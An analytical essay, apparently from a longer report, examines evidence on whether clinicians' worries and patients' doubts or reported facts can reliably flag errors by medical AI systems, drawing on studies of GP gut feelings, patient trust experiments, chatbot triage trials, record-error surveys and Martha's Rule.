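A family doctor sometimes feels that something is wrong with a patient before she can say what. Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, pooled four studies that compared patients about whom a doctor had recorded such a feeling with patients about whom the doctor had not. The odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.24 times as high in the first group, with a plausible range of 2.26 to 7.94. The counts behind that figure show how much depends on who the patients are:

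| Patients | Had cancer, with a gut feeling | Had cancer, without one | Share of cancers preceded by a gut feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish general practice | 8 of 256 (3%) | 22 of 4,262 (0.5%) | 27% |
| Abdominal symptoms, six European countries | 64 of 1,097 (6%) | 65 of 5,167 (1.3%) | 50% |
| Norwegian general practice | 58 of 1,515 (4%) | 24 of 3,854 (0.6%) | 71% |
| Danish patients already referred for tests | 69 of 287 (24%) | 138 of 982 (14%) | 33% |

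A gut feeling had the highest predictive value among the referred patients because cancer was more common in that group, even though it was least able to distinguish patients with cancer from those without it there. In the other three groups, at least 94% of gut feelings were false alarms for cancer.

Doctors also investigate more often when they are worried. In the Norwegian study, they investigated 89.5% of the patients they had a gut feeling about and 30.6% of the others. Some cancers in the second group may therefore have gone undiagnosed during the study, which would make gut feelings look more accurate than they were.

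A later Spanish study, *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* (2022), counted other serious diseases as well. Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues asked 155 family doctors how they felt after each consultation about a new problem. The doctors felt alarmed in 22% of consultations. Their alarm preceded 59% of the serious diagnoses made in the next two months. A serious diagnosis followed 12% of the alarms within two months and 18% within six months.

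The doctors felt reassured in most other consultations, and 2.5% of those patients had a serious diagnosis within two months, compared with 4.6% of all patients. About four in ten of the serious diagnoses were in patients whose doctor hadn't been alarmed. If an AI reports a possible cancer and the doctor feels that all is well, that feeling is some evidence against the AI's result, but not enough to dismiss it without a check.

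### From worry about a patient to doubt about an AI

These studies show that a concern can be informative even if the person can't explain it, so a flag form shouldn't reject a flag for lack of a reason. However, the nurses and doctors were predicting illness, not AI error. A worried nurse has grounds to flag the AI only if it disagrees with her by rating the patient as low-risk. Neither the Mayo study nor the cancer studies recorded an AI's assessment of the same patients, so we can't tell from them how often a clinician would be right to worry about a patient whom an AI rated as low-risk.

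Wan and colleagues found that adding the observation counts more than doubled the predictive value of the vital-signs score. But that score is a simple sum of points, and a modern AI might already use much of the same information. Some models have learned from clinicians' suspicions without anyone intending it. The Epic Sepsis Model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when researchers used data from before a clinician ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. When such a model flags a patient a doctor is already worried about, the alert may be due to steps she has already taken.

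Clinicians also get more practice at judging patients than at judging AI. Romero-Brufau and colleagues suggest that nurses learn to recognise deterioration because they watch patients closely and soon find out what happens to them. A nurse who doubts an AI's output may never learn whether it was wrong. Her skill at spotting a sick patient may therefore not help her spot a faulty result, particularly if the fault is in an image she isn't trained to read.

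### Why clinicians keep doubts to themselves

A clinician who accepts an AI's output can usually move on to the next patient, but one who disagrees has more work to do. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an analysis in *The BMJ*, describes an endocrinologist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool rates it as highly suspicious for cancer. To override the tool, she has to reassure the patient, document her decision and justify not taking a biopsy. If the AI is right, the patient's treatment is delayed and she may be liable.

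Junior staff face a further obstacle if they need a senior colleague's permission to question a result. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a paper that lists four conditions for meaningful oversight of an AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, the practical ability to intervene and the authority to challenge its recommendations. There is little direct evidence on how often fear of a supervisor or of punishment stops clinicians from reporting AI errors. Such fear could be well founded, given the US Senate subcommittee's findings on possible pressure to follow insurers' software.

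Other clinicians doubt their own judgement. Participants in the heart-sound experiment lost confidence in it as the AI got worse, and a nurse with only a vague worry has even less evidence to set against a precise risk score. Wan and colleagues note that nurses find it hard to express or justify a concern based on subtle changes, particularly if neither the vital signs nor a prediction model supports it. Some family doctors also told researchers that they had left a gut feeling out of a referral because it was "nothing big". Others said that specialists had rejected referrals that were based on a gut feeling, and that those patients later turned out to have cancer.

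Clinicians may also stop reporting concerns if nothing happens when they do. At the Mayo Clinic, nurses with the highest level of worry called a doctor or other responsible clinician in 98% of cases, but that person came to the bedside in only 43%. Some calls may have needed only advice or a prescription. But nurses have less reason to call again if nobody came to see their patients after several earlier calls.

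In the Mayo Clinic's radiology department, by contrast, staff can submit a ticket when they find an error in one of the department's own AI tools (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026, *State of the AI*). The system sorts tickets by severity, the IT team looks for the cause, and the person who reported the problem hears when it has been resolved. In 2024, imaging specialists kept reporting that a tool for outlining blood vessels in the head and neck had produced no result. Each failure looked different, and the team found the cause only when it examined them together. The tool couldn't handle the large images and thin slices from a new type of scanner.

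Those failures were easy to notice because the tool produced nothing. Specialists had to outline the vessels by hand, which raised the median turnaround time from 19 to 44 minutes. A wrong but plausible output gives staff less reason to submit a ticket. For nine of the department's 17 tools, the software keeps no formal record of whether the reviewer accepted the output. If no ticket arrives, the department can't tell whether the reviewer agreed, had doubts but was too busy to report them, or didn't look.

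In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants said they weren't monitoring their AI at all, many because their projects were still at an early stage. A regulator learns of a fault only if someone notices it, attributes it to the AI and reports it.

Clinicians can also stay silent because they never had a doubt. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails, and rely on it more when they are busy. Clinicians who rely on an AI for years may also lose the skill to do the task without it. Protecting staff from blame would encourage them to voice their doubts, but it wouldn't help clinicians who no longer notice anything wrong.

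### Whether clinicians can be the last safeguard

Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude in the *BMJ* that clinicians can't be relied on as a failsafe. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, which assumes that doctors can look after patients while reliably catching the errors of complex systems whose workings they can't inspect. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that doctors lack the time and attention to do both, and that the arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) similarly calls human oversight more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection.

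The main reply is that nobody else is in the clinician's position. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), by the legal scholar Nicholson Price, says that regulators and hospitals can do some of the checking, but much of it falls to the clinician in the room, who "presumably knows the patient". Price doesn't claim that clinicians do this well. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, reports that he describes them as the last line of defence, but that scholars have found they often fail to identify flawed models. Price also warns that small hospitals without the staff to test an AI may leave that work to their clinicians too.

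A clinician can supply a fact or a worry that the AI lacks without being able to guarantee that its other outputs are safe. The evidence from wards and clinics supports asking clinicians for these facts and worries, but not for that guarantee. Nurses' worries are informative, but there is no sign that a lack of worry means a nurse has checked the AI.

A flag would also suit the endocrinologist better than an override. She could record that the lump looks like a cyst and ask a colleague to examine the images, instead of choosing between an unnecessary biopsy and sole responsibility for a missed cancer. But if the flag requires as much paperwork as the override, she'll have little reason to use it.

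## Whether patients can judge that the AI will serve them badly

A patient may doubt an AI result because she thinks she is unlike other patients, or because the result conflicts with what she notices about her own health. The woman with the repaired retina is right that she is unusual, but her all-clear may still be correct. A patient who is told that both his eyes are healthy, but who can read with only one of them, has good reason to think the result is wrong, even if he is typical in every other way.

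Most research on these judgements uses volunteers who imagine being patients. Such experiments can show what makes people doubt an AI, but only some can test whether the doubts are correct.

### The feeling of being unlike other patients

*Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports a series of experiments on why people are reluctant to let an AI provide their care. It attributes this reluctance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI is less able than a person to take account of a patient's own characteristics and circumstances. This worry is a belief about the provider, which makes it distinct from a patient's belief that they are unique.

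| Study | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Willingness to use care from an AI or a comparable human | Lower for the AI |
| 2 | How much people would pay to switch provider | More to switch from AI to human than the reverse |
| 3A–3C | Preference for the more accurate of two providers | Weaker if the more accurate one was an AI |
| 4 | Choices between providers that differed in type, accuracy and price | Provider type mattered most, with accuracy a close second |
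| 5 | Whether people who felt more unique were more reluctant | They were |
| 6 | Whether uniqueness neglect accounted for the reluctance | It did, statistically |
| 7 | An AI described as personalised | Reluctance disappeared |
| 8 | Care for someone else | Reluctance disappeared |
| 9 | An AI that only supported a human's decision | Reluctance disappeared |

Study 5 measured how unique participants considered themselves to be, not how unusual their medical histories were. Participants knew that the AI and the human were equally accurate, but their reluctance to use the AI could still be rational, because average accuracy may not hold for an unusual patient.

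Study 8 gives more reason for doubt. Participants seemed to regard themselves as exceptions. If they had simply thought that AI handles individual differences badly, they should have been wary of it for other people too, but they were not. Some participants could be exceptions, but not all. If an AI is correct for 90% of patients, the patients' individual chances of a correct result must average 90%, so they can't all be below 90%.

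The reluctance also has limits. In Studies 3A–3C, participants chose between two providers on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, point out that whenever the AI was more accurate than the human, the average rating favoured the AI (4.64 to 5.97). Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, reply that they never claimed people always reject AI, only that people see AI as a disadvantage and weigh it against accuracy and price. The data support both points. In Study 4, individuals differed so widely that a sizeable minority probably preferred the AI.

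*Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey, in which 2,675 American adults were asked to imagine they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea and to choose between a specialist doctor and an AI clinic. After weighting to match the US population, 52.9% chose the doctor and 47.1% the AI. If the family doctor said that studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists, the odds of choosing it rose by 48%. A clinic that advertises its AI's accuracy might therefore receive fewer flags from all patients, including those whose results are wrong.

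People's backgrounds also influenced their choices. The odds of choosing the AI were about 35% lower among political conservatives and among people who considered religion important, and they rose with education. None of these traits obviously affects whether software can diagnose leukaemia. Black respondents had 27% lower odds of choosing the AI than white respondents, and this difference is harder to dismiss because some algorithms have served Black patients worse, such as the one that used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Distrust based on that history may be a good reason to audit a system, but a reviewer can't use it to identify which of the system's outputs are wrong.

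Patients may prefer doctors partly because they overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, by Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, traces resistance to medical AI partly to this illusion and partly to the difficulty of understanding algorithms. A patient may ask for an ophthalmologist because she thinks she knows how he would read her photograph, when his reasoning is nearly as obscure to her as the software's.

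### Doubts that change with the description of the workflow

The most recent experiments concern eye care. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues asked people in Germany to imagine four consultations, including a screening for diabetic eye disease. In the first experiment, with 489 participants, the doctor used no AI, an AI that highlighted features in the images, or an AI that also suggested a diagnosis. Participants rated statements such as "This medical provider would not take my unique circumstances into account" from 1 to 7.

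The average rating was 2.96 without AI, 2.93 with the highlighting and 3.24 with the suggested diagnosis. All three are below the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to disagree that the doctor would overlook what was particular to them. They might have worried more about a service like the imaginary retinal one, in which no doctor makes the decision. The increase with the suggested diagnosis was small and was not significant when the researchers included people who had misremembered what the AI did.

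In the second experiment, with 570 participants, the suggested diagnosis raised concern about being overlooked only if the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together. If the doctor formed an opinion first, participants rated the two kinds of AI about equally. The stories never mentioned what the AI had found or whether the doctor agreed with it, so the differences in concern did not depend on any information about whether the AI was right.

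These worries might not lead to many flags. In the first experiment, participants were about as willing to follow the doctor's advice whichever kind of AI the doctor used. Of the 625 people who began the experiment, Schaffernak and colleagues excluded 95 (15%) because they could not say correctly how the doctor had used AI. A real patient with other things on her mind may do no better, and she can't flag an AI's result if she believes a doctor produced it.

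### Why feeling unique may not find errors

Suppose 80% of the retinal service's 10,000 patients feel that a machine would miss something about them, and that this feeling is equally common whether or not the AI has read their photographs correctly. If all 8,000 ask for a doctor, their flags will include 400 of the AI's 500 errors, the same number that 8,000 random checks would find on average.

Patients' feeling that they are atypical would be a more useful trigger for review if it were stronger or more common among those whose AI results are wrong. It may be, because some people who feel atypical have unusual illnesses or have had operations that the developers' tests left out. Researchers would need to check whether the AI is less accurate for patients who feel more atypical. Neither the studies by Longoni and colleagues nor the later surveys and vignette experiments did this, because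 their participants imagined being ill and had no real results to check.

The retinal service could make the comparison itself. Before taking photographs, it would ask 2,000 patients how different they think they are from other people with diabetes and, separately, how different they think their eyes are. Specialists would then read every photograph without seeing the answers. An error rate of 5% would produce about 100 wrong results, enough to detect a strong link between the answers and the errors. The question about eyes seems more likely to be informative, because people can feel unusual for many reasons unrelated to the retina.

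### Telling a wrong answer from a right one

A patient who sees an AI's answer can also judge it. In the preprint *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how well laypeople do this. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025. The researchers took 150 medical questions and doctors' replies to them from HealthTap, an online health service, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low. They then selected 30 high-accuracy answers, 30 low-accuracy answers and 30 doctors' replies.

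In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with an answer, without knowing who or what had written it:

| | Doctor's answer | Accurate AI answer | Inaccurate AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who judged it valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| How well participants understood it (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

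If we count each "not valid" as a flag, participants flagged 13% of the inaccurate AI answers and 5% of the accurate ones. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of an error by 2.6, so participants did better than guessing, but they did not flag 87% of the inaccurate answers. At the same rates, the retinal service's patients would flag 65 of its 500 errors and 475 of its 9,500 correct results, and about 12% of the flags would identify an error. The gap between 13% and 5% may be partly luck, since it is based on 30 answers of each kind.

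Participants rejected the doctors' answers more often than the inaccurate AI answers. They also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, so they may have been judging the answers partly by how clearly they were written. The laypeople in the MIT and Columbia mole experiment were also misled most when a wrong answer came with a fluent explanation.

Telling people that an AI wrote the answers didn't help them identify the inaccurate ones. In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly assigned 100 people to be told that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. Participants trusted the accurate AI answers less when they were labeled as an AI's than as a doctor's, but the labels didn't significantly affect trust in the inaccurate ones. A notice that "AI produced this result" could therefore increase false flags without increasing correct ones.

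Some of the "inaccurate" answers may not have been wrong. An answer was classed as inaccurate if three of the four physicians said "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate and the fourth said "yes". Participants also judged answers to someone else's question and knew nothing more about the case. A parent who asks about her baby's cough knows how the baby looks and might notice that an answer doesn't fit. GPT-3 is also several generations out of date, and its answers averaged only about 40 words.

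### Chatbots that did better without their users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), people could question the AI. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on what each patient should do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to act as the patient, decide what to do and name the conditions they had considered.

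Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Chose the right course of action when working alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
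| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The table points to two separate failures. The models mentioned relevant conditions less often in conversation with users than when given the full scenario, probably because users hadn't passed on all the facts. Users also often left the relevant condition out of their final answers even after a model mentioned it.

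The second failure bears directly on flags. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their lists were barely more accurate than the models' suggestions. If every condition they listed came from the models, participants left out about 44% of the wrong suggestions and 31% of the right ones. If leaving out a suggestion counted as flagging it, a flag would multiply the odds that the suggestion was wrong by only about 1.4. This is a rough estimate, because participants could also add conditions of their own.

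Bean and colleagues describe users who noticed a chatbot's mistake and steered the conversation away from it. One chatbot gave a British participant part of an American phone number and recommended calling the Australian emergency line. Anyone in Britain could see that this answer was wrong. But when two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Lying down in a dark room is a plausible remedy for a headache, and the person who got that advice had no way of knowing what the other had been told.

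All three models are now out of date. A newer chatbot may be better at asking for missing facts, which would reduce the first failure. It might not reduce the second, which depends on what users can recognise.

### Good news, bad news and the wish for more tests

Patients' reactions also depend on the result. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* summarises five studies in which people were less willing to follow an AI that told them they didn't need care than one that told them something was wrong. In a screening service, this could lead patients to flag all-clears more often than other results, and all-clears are where a missed disease would be. But people who distrust good news will distrust correct all-clears too.

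*Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, 2025) reports how 1,606 American adults responded to imaginary lung scan results. When a radiologist working without AI recommended a repeat scan in six months, 63% of participants chose to wait and the rest wanted a more detailed scan immediately. When an AI had rated the risk higher than the radiologist did, 48% chose to wait. When the AI had rated the risk lower than the radiologist did and the radiologist wanted the detailed scan immediately, 64.5% followed the radiologist.

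Participants had no scan to examine, so they couldn't have known whether the AI or the radiologist was right. Their reactions depended partly on how much medical care they generally wanted. People who like to do everything possible agreed more with a radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI did, and less with one who recommended less. Wanting more testing may be a good reason to discuss the plan with a doctor. But if it counted as a sign of AI error, the same people would flag every all-clear, whatever the photographs showed.

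### Asking for facts instead of doubts

Patients may not need to judge the AI at all. The woman with the repaired retina doesn't have to know that the AI's maker excludes eyes like hers if someone asks whether she has had eye surgery, because the service can then compare her answer with the AI's tested limits.

An open question such as "Do you want a doctor to check this?" is much harder for a patient to answer than a checklist. She has to judge a photograph she can't read and software she knows nothing about, and perhaps decide whether her worry is worth a doctor's time. A checklist asks about previous surgery, pregnancy, or an age outside the range that the developers tested. If she ticks a box, her answer triggers AI escalation under a rule, using a fact that the photograph doesn't contain. Her answer isn't strictly a flag, because she hasn't expressed any doubt.

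The chatbot conversations offer some indirect support for asking patients specific questions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them and found that in 16 the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, even though the user had the scenario in front of them. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. Thirty conversations about imaginary illnesses can't show how real patients would answer a form. But real patients would probably leave out facts too, since a patient who remembers her eye operation may not realise that it matters.

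Whether a checklist finds more errors than an open question depends on how often the AI is wrong for the patients who report something on it. With the rates from Shekar and colleagues' experiment, the open question would produce 540 flags and find 65 errors. Those rates may overstate how well patients can judge a retinal grade, because a written answer gives a layperson more to judge. Suppose that 600 of the 10,000 patients have something on the checklist and 540 of them report it, so the doctors read the same number of photographs. They would find 81 errors if the AI were wrong for 15% of those 540 patients, but only 43 if it were wrong for 8%. The two methods would find the same number of errors at about 12%.

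To choose its questions well, the service therefore needs to know how often the AI is wrong for the patients each question describes. The developers may not know, because they left those patients out of their trials. The service can find out by having doctors review the AI's decision for everyone who ticks a box and recording the errors separately for each question. It might drop a question if doctors hardly ever find an error for the patients who tick it, unless the maker's instructions forbid using the AI for those patients.

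A checklist also covers only the limits that someone has thought of. It won't include a question about whether the technician photographed the same eye twice, and if it were long enough to cover every such mishap, patients would get tired and tick "no" throughout. A broader question about facts could fill some of the gap: "Is there anything about your eyes or today's photographs that we may not know?" Patients would still have to decide what is relevant, but they wouldn't have to judge the AI.

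The checklist should come before the result, because whether the news is good might affect a patient's willingness to mention her surgical history. The open question has to come after the result so that patients can raise doubts about the result itself, such as those of the man who can read his letter with only one eye.

Asking patients questions can also reassure them. In the survey by Robertson and colleagues, promising a 45-minute interview with a counsellor about the patient's perspective raised the odds of choosing the AI clinic by 27%. Promising that the AI would tailor its advice using 36 facts about the patient made no significant difference, although describing an AI as personalised had removed the reluctance in Longoni and colleagues' Study 7. If patients believe the clinic has taken their circumstances into account, they may be less inclined to ask for a doctor later. That is reasonable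 if someone acts on their answers, but if neither the AI nor a reviewer reads them, the form could suppress open flags that would have found some of the errors.

The service could test the two approaches together. It would give every patient the checklist before the photographs and the open question after the result. For several months, specialists would read all the photographs without seeing the answers to either. The service could then count the errors that only the checklist found, those that only the open question found, and those that neither found.

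## What patients report reliably: wrong facts in the record and worsening illness

Patients already report facts about themselves through systems unrelated to AI. Many US patients can read their doctors' notes online and point out mistakes. In English hospitals, patients and families can phone for an urgent review if they think the patient is getting worse. These reports don't require anyone to judge software, and they can provide information that an AI lacks.

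### Mistakes that patients find in their notes

Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, report a survey of patients at three US health systems that shared doctors' notes online. Of the 22,889 respondents who had read at least one note in the past year, 4,830 (21%) said they had found a mistake other than a spelling or typing error. Of these, 2,043 (42%) called their most serious one at least somewhat serious, including 480 who called it very serious. The researchers could classify 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes, some of which fell into two categories. The most relevant to AI were:

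| Kind of mistake | Share of descriptions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 27.5% | Lung cancer in a patient who said they had never had it |
| Medical history | 23.9% | No pain in the hand, although pain was the reason for the visit |
| Medicines or allergies | 14.0% | An infusion dose that was wrong by a factor of ten |
| Tests, procedures or results | 8.4% | Two cancerous lymph nodes in the summary, three in the full report |
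| Physical examination | 6.7% | An examination that the patient said never took place |
| Conversation with the doctor | 6.7% | A discussion of risks that the patient said never took place |
| Wrong patient | 6.5% | A plan to change medication because of another patient's results |
| Wrong side of the body | 3.4% | The wrong eye for a planned operation |

These are mistakes as patients saw them, and the survey didn't ask clinicians to confirm them. Only 22% of the invited patients responded, and those who had found a mistake may have been more willing to respond. The 21% is the share of readers who had ever found a mistake, so it doesn't measure how many notes contain one.

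Other surveys have the same weakness. In *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 26 of 210 patients identified errors, but for privacy reasons the researchers couldn't find out how many errors the records contained. They caution that some reported errors may be disagreements between patient and clinician.

Some reports need little checking. One woman found a note describing her as a man with a history of binge drinking, and a patient is very unlikely to be wrong about her own sex. A second document can settle many other reports, as the full pathology report did for the lymph nodes. But if a note records that a surgeon explained the risks and the patient says he didn't, there may be no way to tell who is right.

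Patients' reports can also be specific enough to act on. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* examined 1,655 comments patients left on their records. About 36% pointed out an error or omission or disputed something in the record, and patients commonly explained how to correct it. One patient wrote that the note had the wrong foot. A reviewer can check that claim, but a patient's belief that she is unlike other people gives the reviewer nothing specific to check. However, 24% of the comments contained complaints, for example about a rude doctor, so someone has to pick out the factual corrections.

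### How a wrong fact becomes a wrong AI result

Suppose an AI uses patients' records to recommend antibiotics. One woman's record omits her severe allergy to penicillin, so the AI recommends a type of penicillin that would suit most people with her infection. Nothing in the record looks unusual, so the software doesn't escalate the case, and a doctor or second AI reviewing the recommendation with the same record will probably agree with it. Unless a relative or another hospital knows about the allergy, only the patient can prevent the mistake.

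In the focus groups for *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, participants who had found errors in their own records doubted that such records were accurate enough to train an AI. One had seen entries for procedures that never happened. A single false entry is unlikely to matter much among millions of training records, but it can determine the result when an AI uses that record to assess the patient.

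A wrong fact can also stay in the record after a clinician corrects the AI's decision. Bell and colleagues note that overworked clinicians copy old parts of a record, including errors, into new notes. If the doctor changes the woman's antibiotic but doesn't add the allergy to her record, the AI may recommend penicillin again the next time she has an infection.

But many errors in a record will never affect an AI's output. The retinal AI uses only photographs, so a wrong medication list doesn't change its grade. A wrong surgical history could still matter if the clinic uses records to exclude patients who have had eye surgery. In *Users' Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records*, medical history was the most common category of serious error, and some patients found operations in their records that they said they had never had.

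When an AI writes the notes, its mistakes can become the input to another AI. Patients are well placed to notice these mistakes because they were at the appointment. The survey by Bell and colleagues dates from 2017, before language models drafted clinical notes, but some respondents found notes describing examinations and conversations that they said had never happened. Patients might notice similar inventions in an AI's draft. A hospital could test this by asking patients to check AI-written notes and having clinicians compare the same notes with recordings of the appointments. The comparison would show how many errors patients caught, how many they missed, and how often they objected to correct statements.

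### Who finds mistakes and who reports them

In the US survey, 12% of note readers with a high-school education or less had found a mistake, compared with 26% of those with a master's or doctoral degree. Bell and colleagues also compared how likely different groups were to report a serious mistake, after adjusting for characteristics such as age, health and the number of notes read:

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of reporting a serious mistake |
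|---|---|---|
| High school or less | Four-year degree | 43% lower |
| Master's or doctoral degree | Four-year degree | 38% higher |
| Speaks a language other than English or Spanish at home | Speaks English at home | 40% lower |
| Asian | White | 37% lower |
| Fair or poor health | Good health or better | 89% higher |

Black patients did not differ significantly from white patients, nor did Hispanic patients from non-Hispanic patients. Only 75 respondents spoke mainly Spanish at home, too few for a reliable comparison.

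People with less education probably notice fewer of the mistakes in their notes, although the survey can't rule out that their notes contain fewer. People who worked in healthcare were more likely than others to have found a mistake (31% compared with 19%), which suggests that medical knowledge helps people spot them. If hospitals rely on patients to correct their records, an AI that uses those records may become more accurate mainly for well-educated patients who speak English.

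*Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record* describes a national survey in Sweden in which about 42% of the patients who found an error or omission did nothing about it. A clinic could make reporting easier by showing patients only the facts that the AI is about to use. Answering "Our records show you have no allergies. Is that right?" takes less time and medical knowledge than reading through the notes, although the clinic would still have to translate the question for some patients.

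### How Martha's Rule works

Martha Mills, 13, died in 2021 after injuring her pancreas in a fall from her bike and developing sepsis in a London hospital. Her parents told staff that she was getting worse, but they say staff repeatedly dismissed their concerns, according to LBC's *Martha's Rule to be extended to every hospital A&E department in England*. In 2022, a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

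Her parents campaigned to give families a way to get help in such a situation, and NHS England announced a national programme in February 2024. Martha's Rule now covers 221 hospital sites for adults and children, according to NHS England's *NHS to expand 'life-saving' Martha's Rule to all A&Es* (2026). Hospitals are due to extend it to emergency departments and to maternity and neonatal units by March 2028.

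The rule has three parts. Staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Staff who are worried about a patient and think the treating team isn't responding can ask a different team for a review. Patients, families and carers can request the same review by phone.

Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Martha's Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026), an article by a law firm, explains that the reviewer should be a suitably skilled clinician from outside the patient's care team. The reviewer assesses the concern or finds the right specialist, and someone should explain the outcome to the caller. Callers don't need to know what is wrong or prove that anything is, but they can't insist on a particular test or treatment. A call therefore works much like a flag, except that it challenges a clinical team's response instead of an AI's decision.

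### What the calls found

Hospitals recorded 19,177 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, according to the law firm's summary of NHS England's figures. Of these, 5,660 (30%) concerned acute deterioration, a rapid worsening of the patient's health. The reviews led to 749 transfers to intensive, enhanced or specialist care and 2,683 other changes in treatment, so about 18% of all calls led to a change in a deteriorating patient's care.

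NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives a breakdown of the calls up to March:

| Who called | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |

Staff calls were twice as likely as family calls to concern deterioration, but families called so much more often that their calls identified more than twice as many cases. A hospital that accepted only staff calls for their higher predictive value would lose the calls that identified most of the deteriorations.

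More than a third of the calls unrelated to acute deterioration raised a different clinical concern, such as a late medicine or a delayed test, and about as many concerned poor communication or plans for going home. A service that counted only calls about deterioration as successes would treat all of these as false alarms and miss the problems they raised.

The most relevant figures for AI compare the calls with hospitals' early warning scores, which use measurements such as heart rate and temperature to identify patients who are getting worse. Hospitals had recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls made between June 2025 and March 2026. In 1,816 of these cases (81%), the score would not have triggered a review. The call led to a transfer or a change in treatment in 1,248 of those 1,816 cases (69%), so the callers evidently had information that the scores did not capture.

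This doesn't show how much patients and families alone added, because the figures on scores include calls from staff. A change in treatment doesn't prove that the patient would otherwise have come to harm, since the category includes further tests, and ward staff might have noticed the problem later. NHS England advises caution and says it doesn't publish the data for statistical comparisons between ways of detecting deterioration. The data leave out patients who got worse without anyone calling, so they can't show the sensitivity of the calls.

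The workload has been modest. LBC reported 1,678 calls in July 2026, the highest monthly total so far. Spread evenly over 221 sites, that is about one call per site every four days. But callers are supposed to raise their concern with the ward first, which filters out worries that a nurse can resolve. A button offered to every patient with an AI result would probably attract more requests, and a smaller share of them might identify a problem.

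Some patients may not think of calling unless staff ask how they are. In 1,854 deterioration cases, staff had asked the daily question about how the patient felt, and in 448 of them (24%) the answer was the reason for the call. About 80% of those calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment. This gives some support to asking patients about their condition instead of waiting for them to raise a concern.

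### Parents who think their child is getting worse

Researchers at Monash University in Melbourne examined what happened when staff in the emergency department and on children's wards routinely asked parents, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" Staff were to ask before taking each set of vital signs after the first assessment and record the answer in the child's electronic record, according to MJA InSight+ (2025).

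The study covered 73,845 emergency visits between November 2020 and December 2022. HealthDay's *Caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* (2025) reports that staff recorded 189,708 answers, of which 4.7% expressed concern. Monash Health's *Trust the parents* reports that caregiver concern was more strongly associated with intensive care admission than any abnormal vital sign was. Staff recorded each answer before they knew whether the child would need intensive care, so hindsight could not have influenced it.

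However, staff recorded an answer for only about a third of the visits. If they asked more often when a child already looked ill, the results may not hold for the other visits. Parents could also have become worried because they saw that the staff were worried. And to plan for the extra reviews, a hospital would need to know what share of worried parents had a critically ill child, which can't be worked out from a strong association alone.

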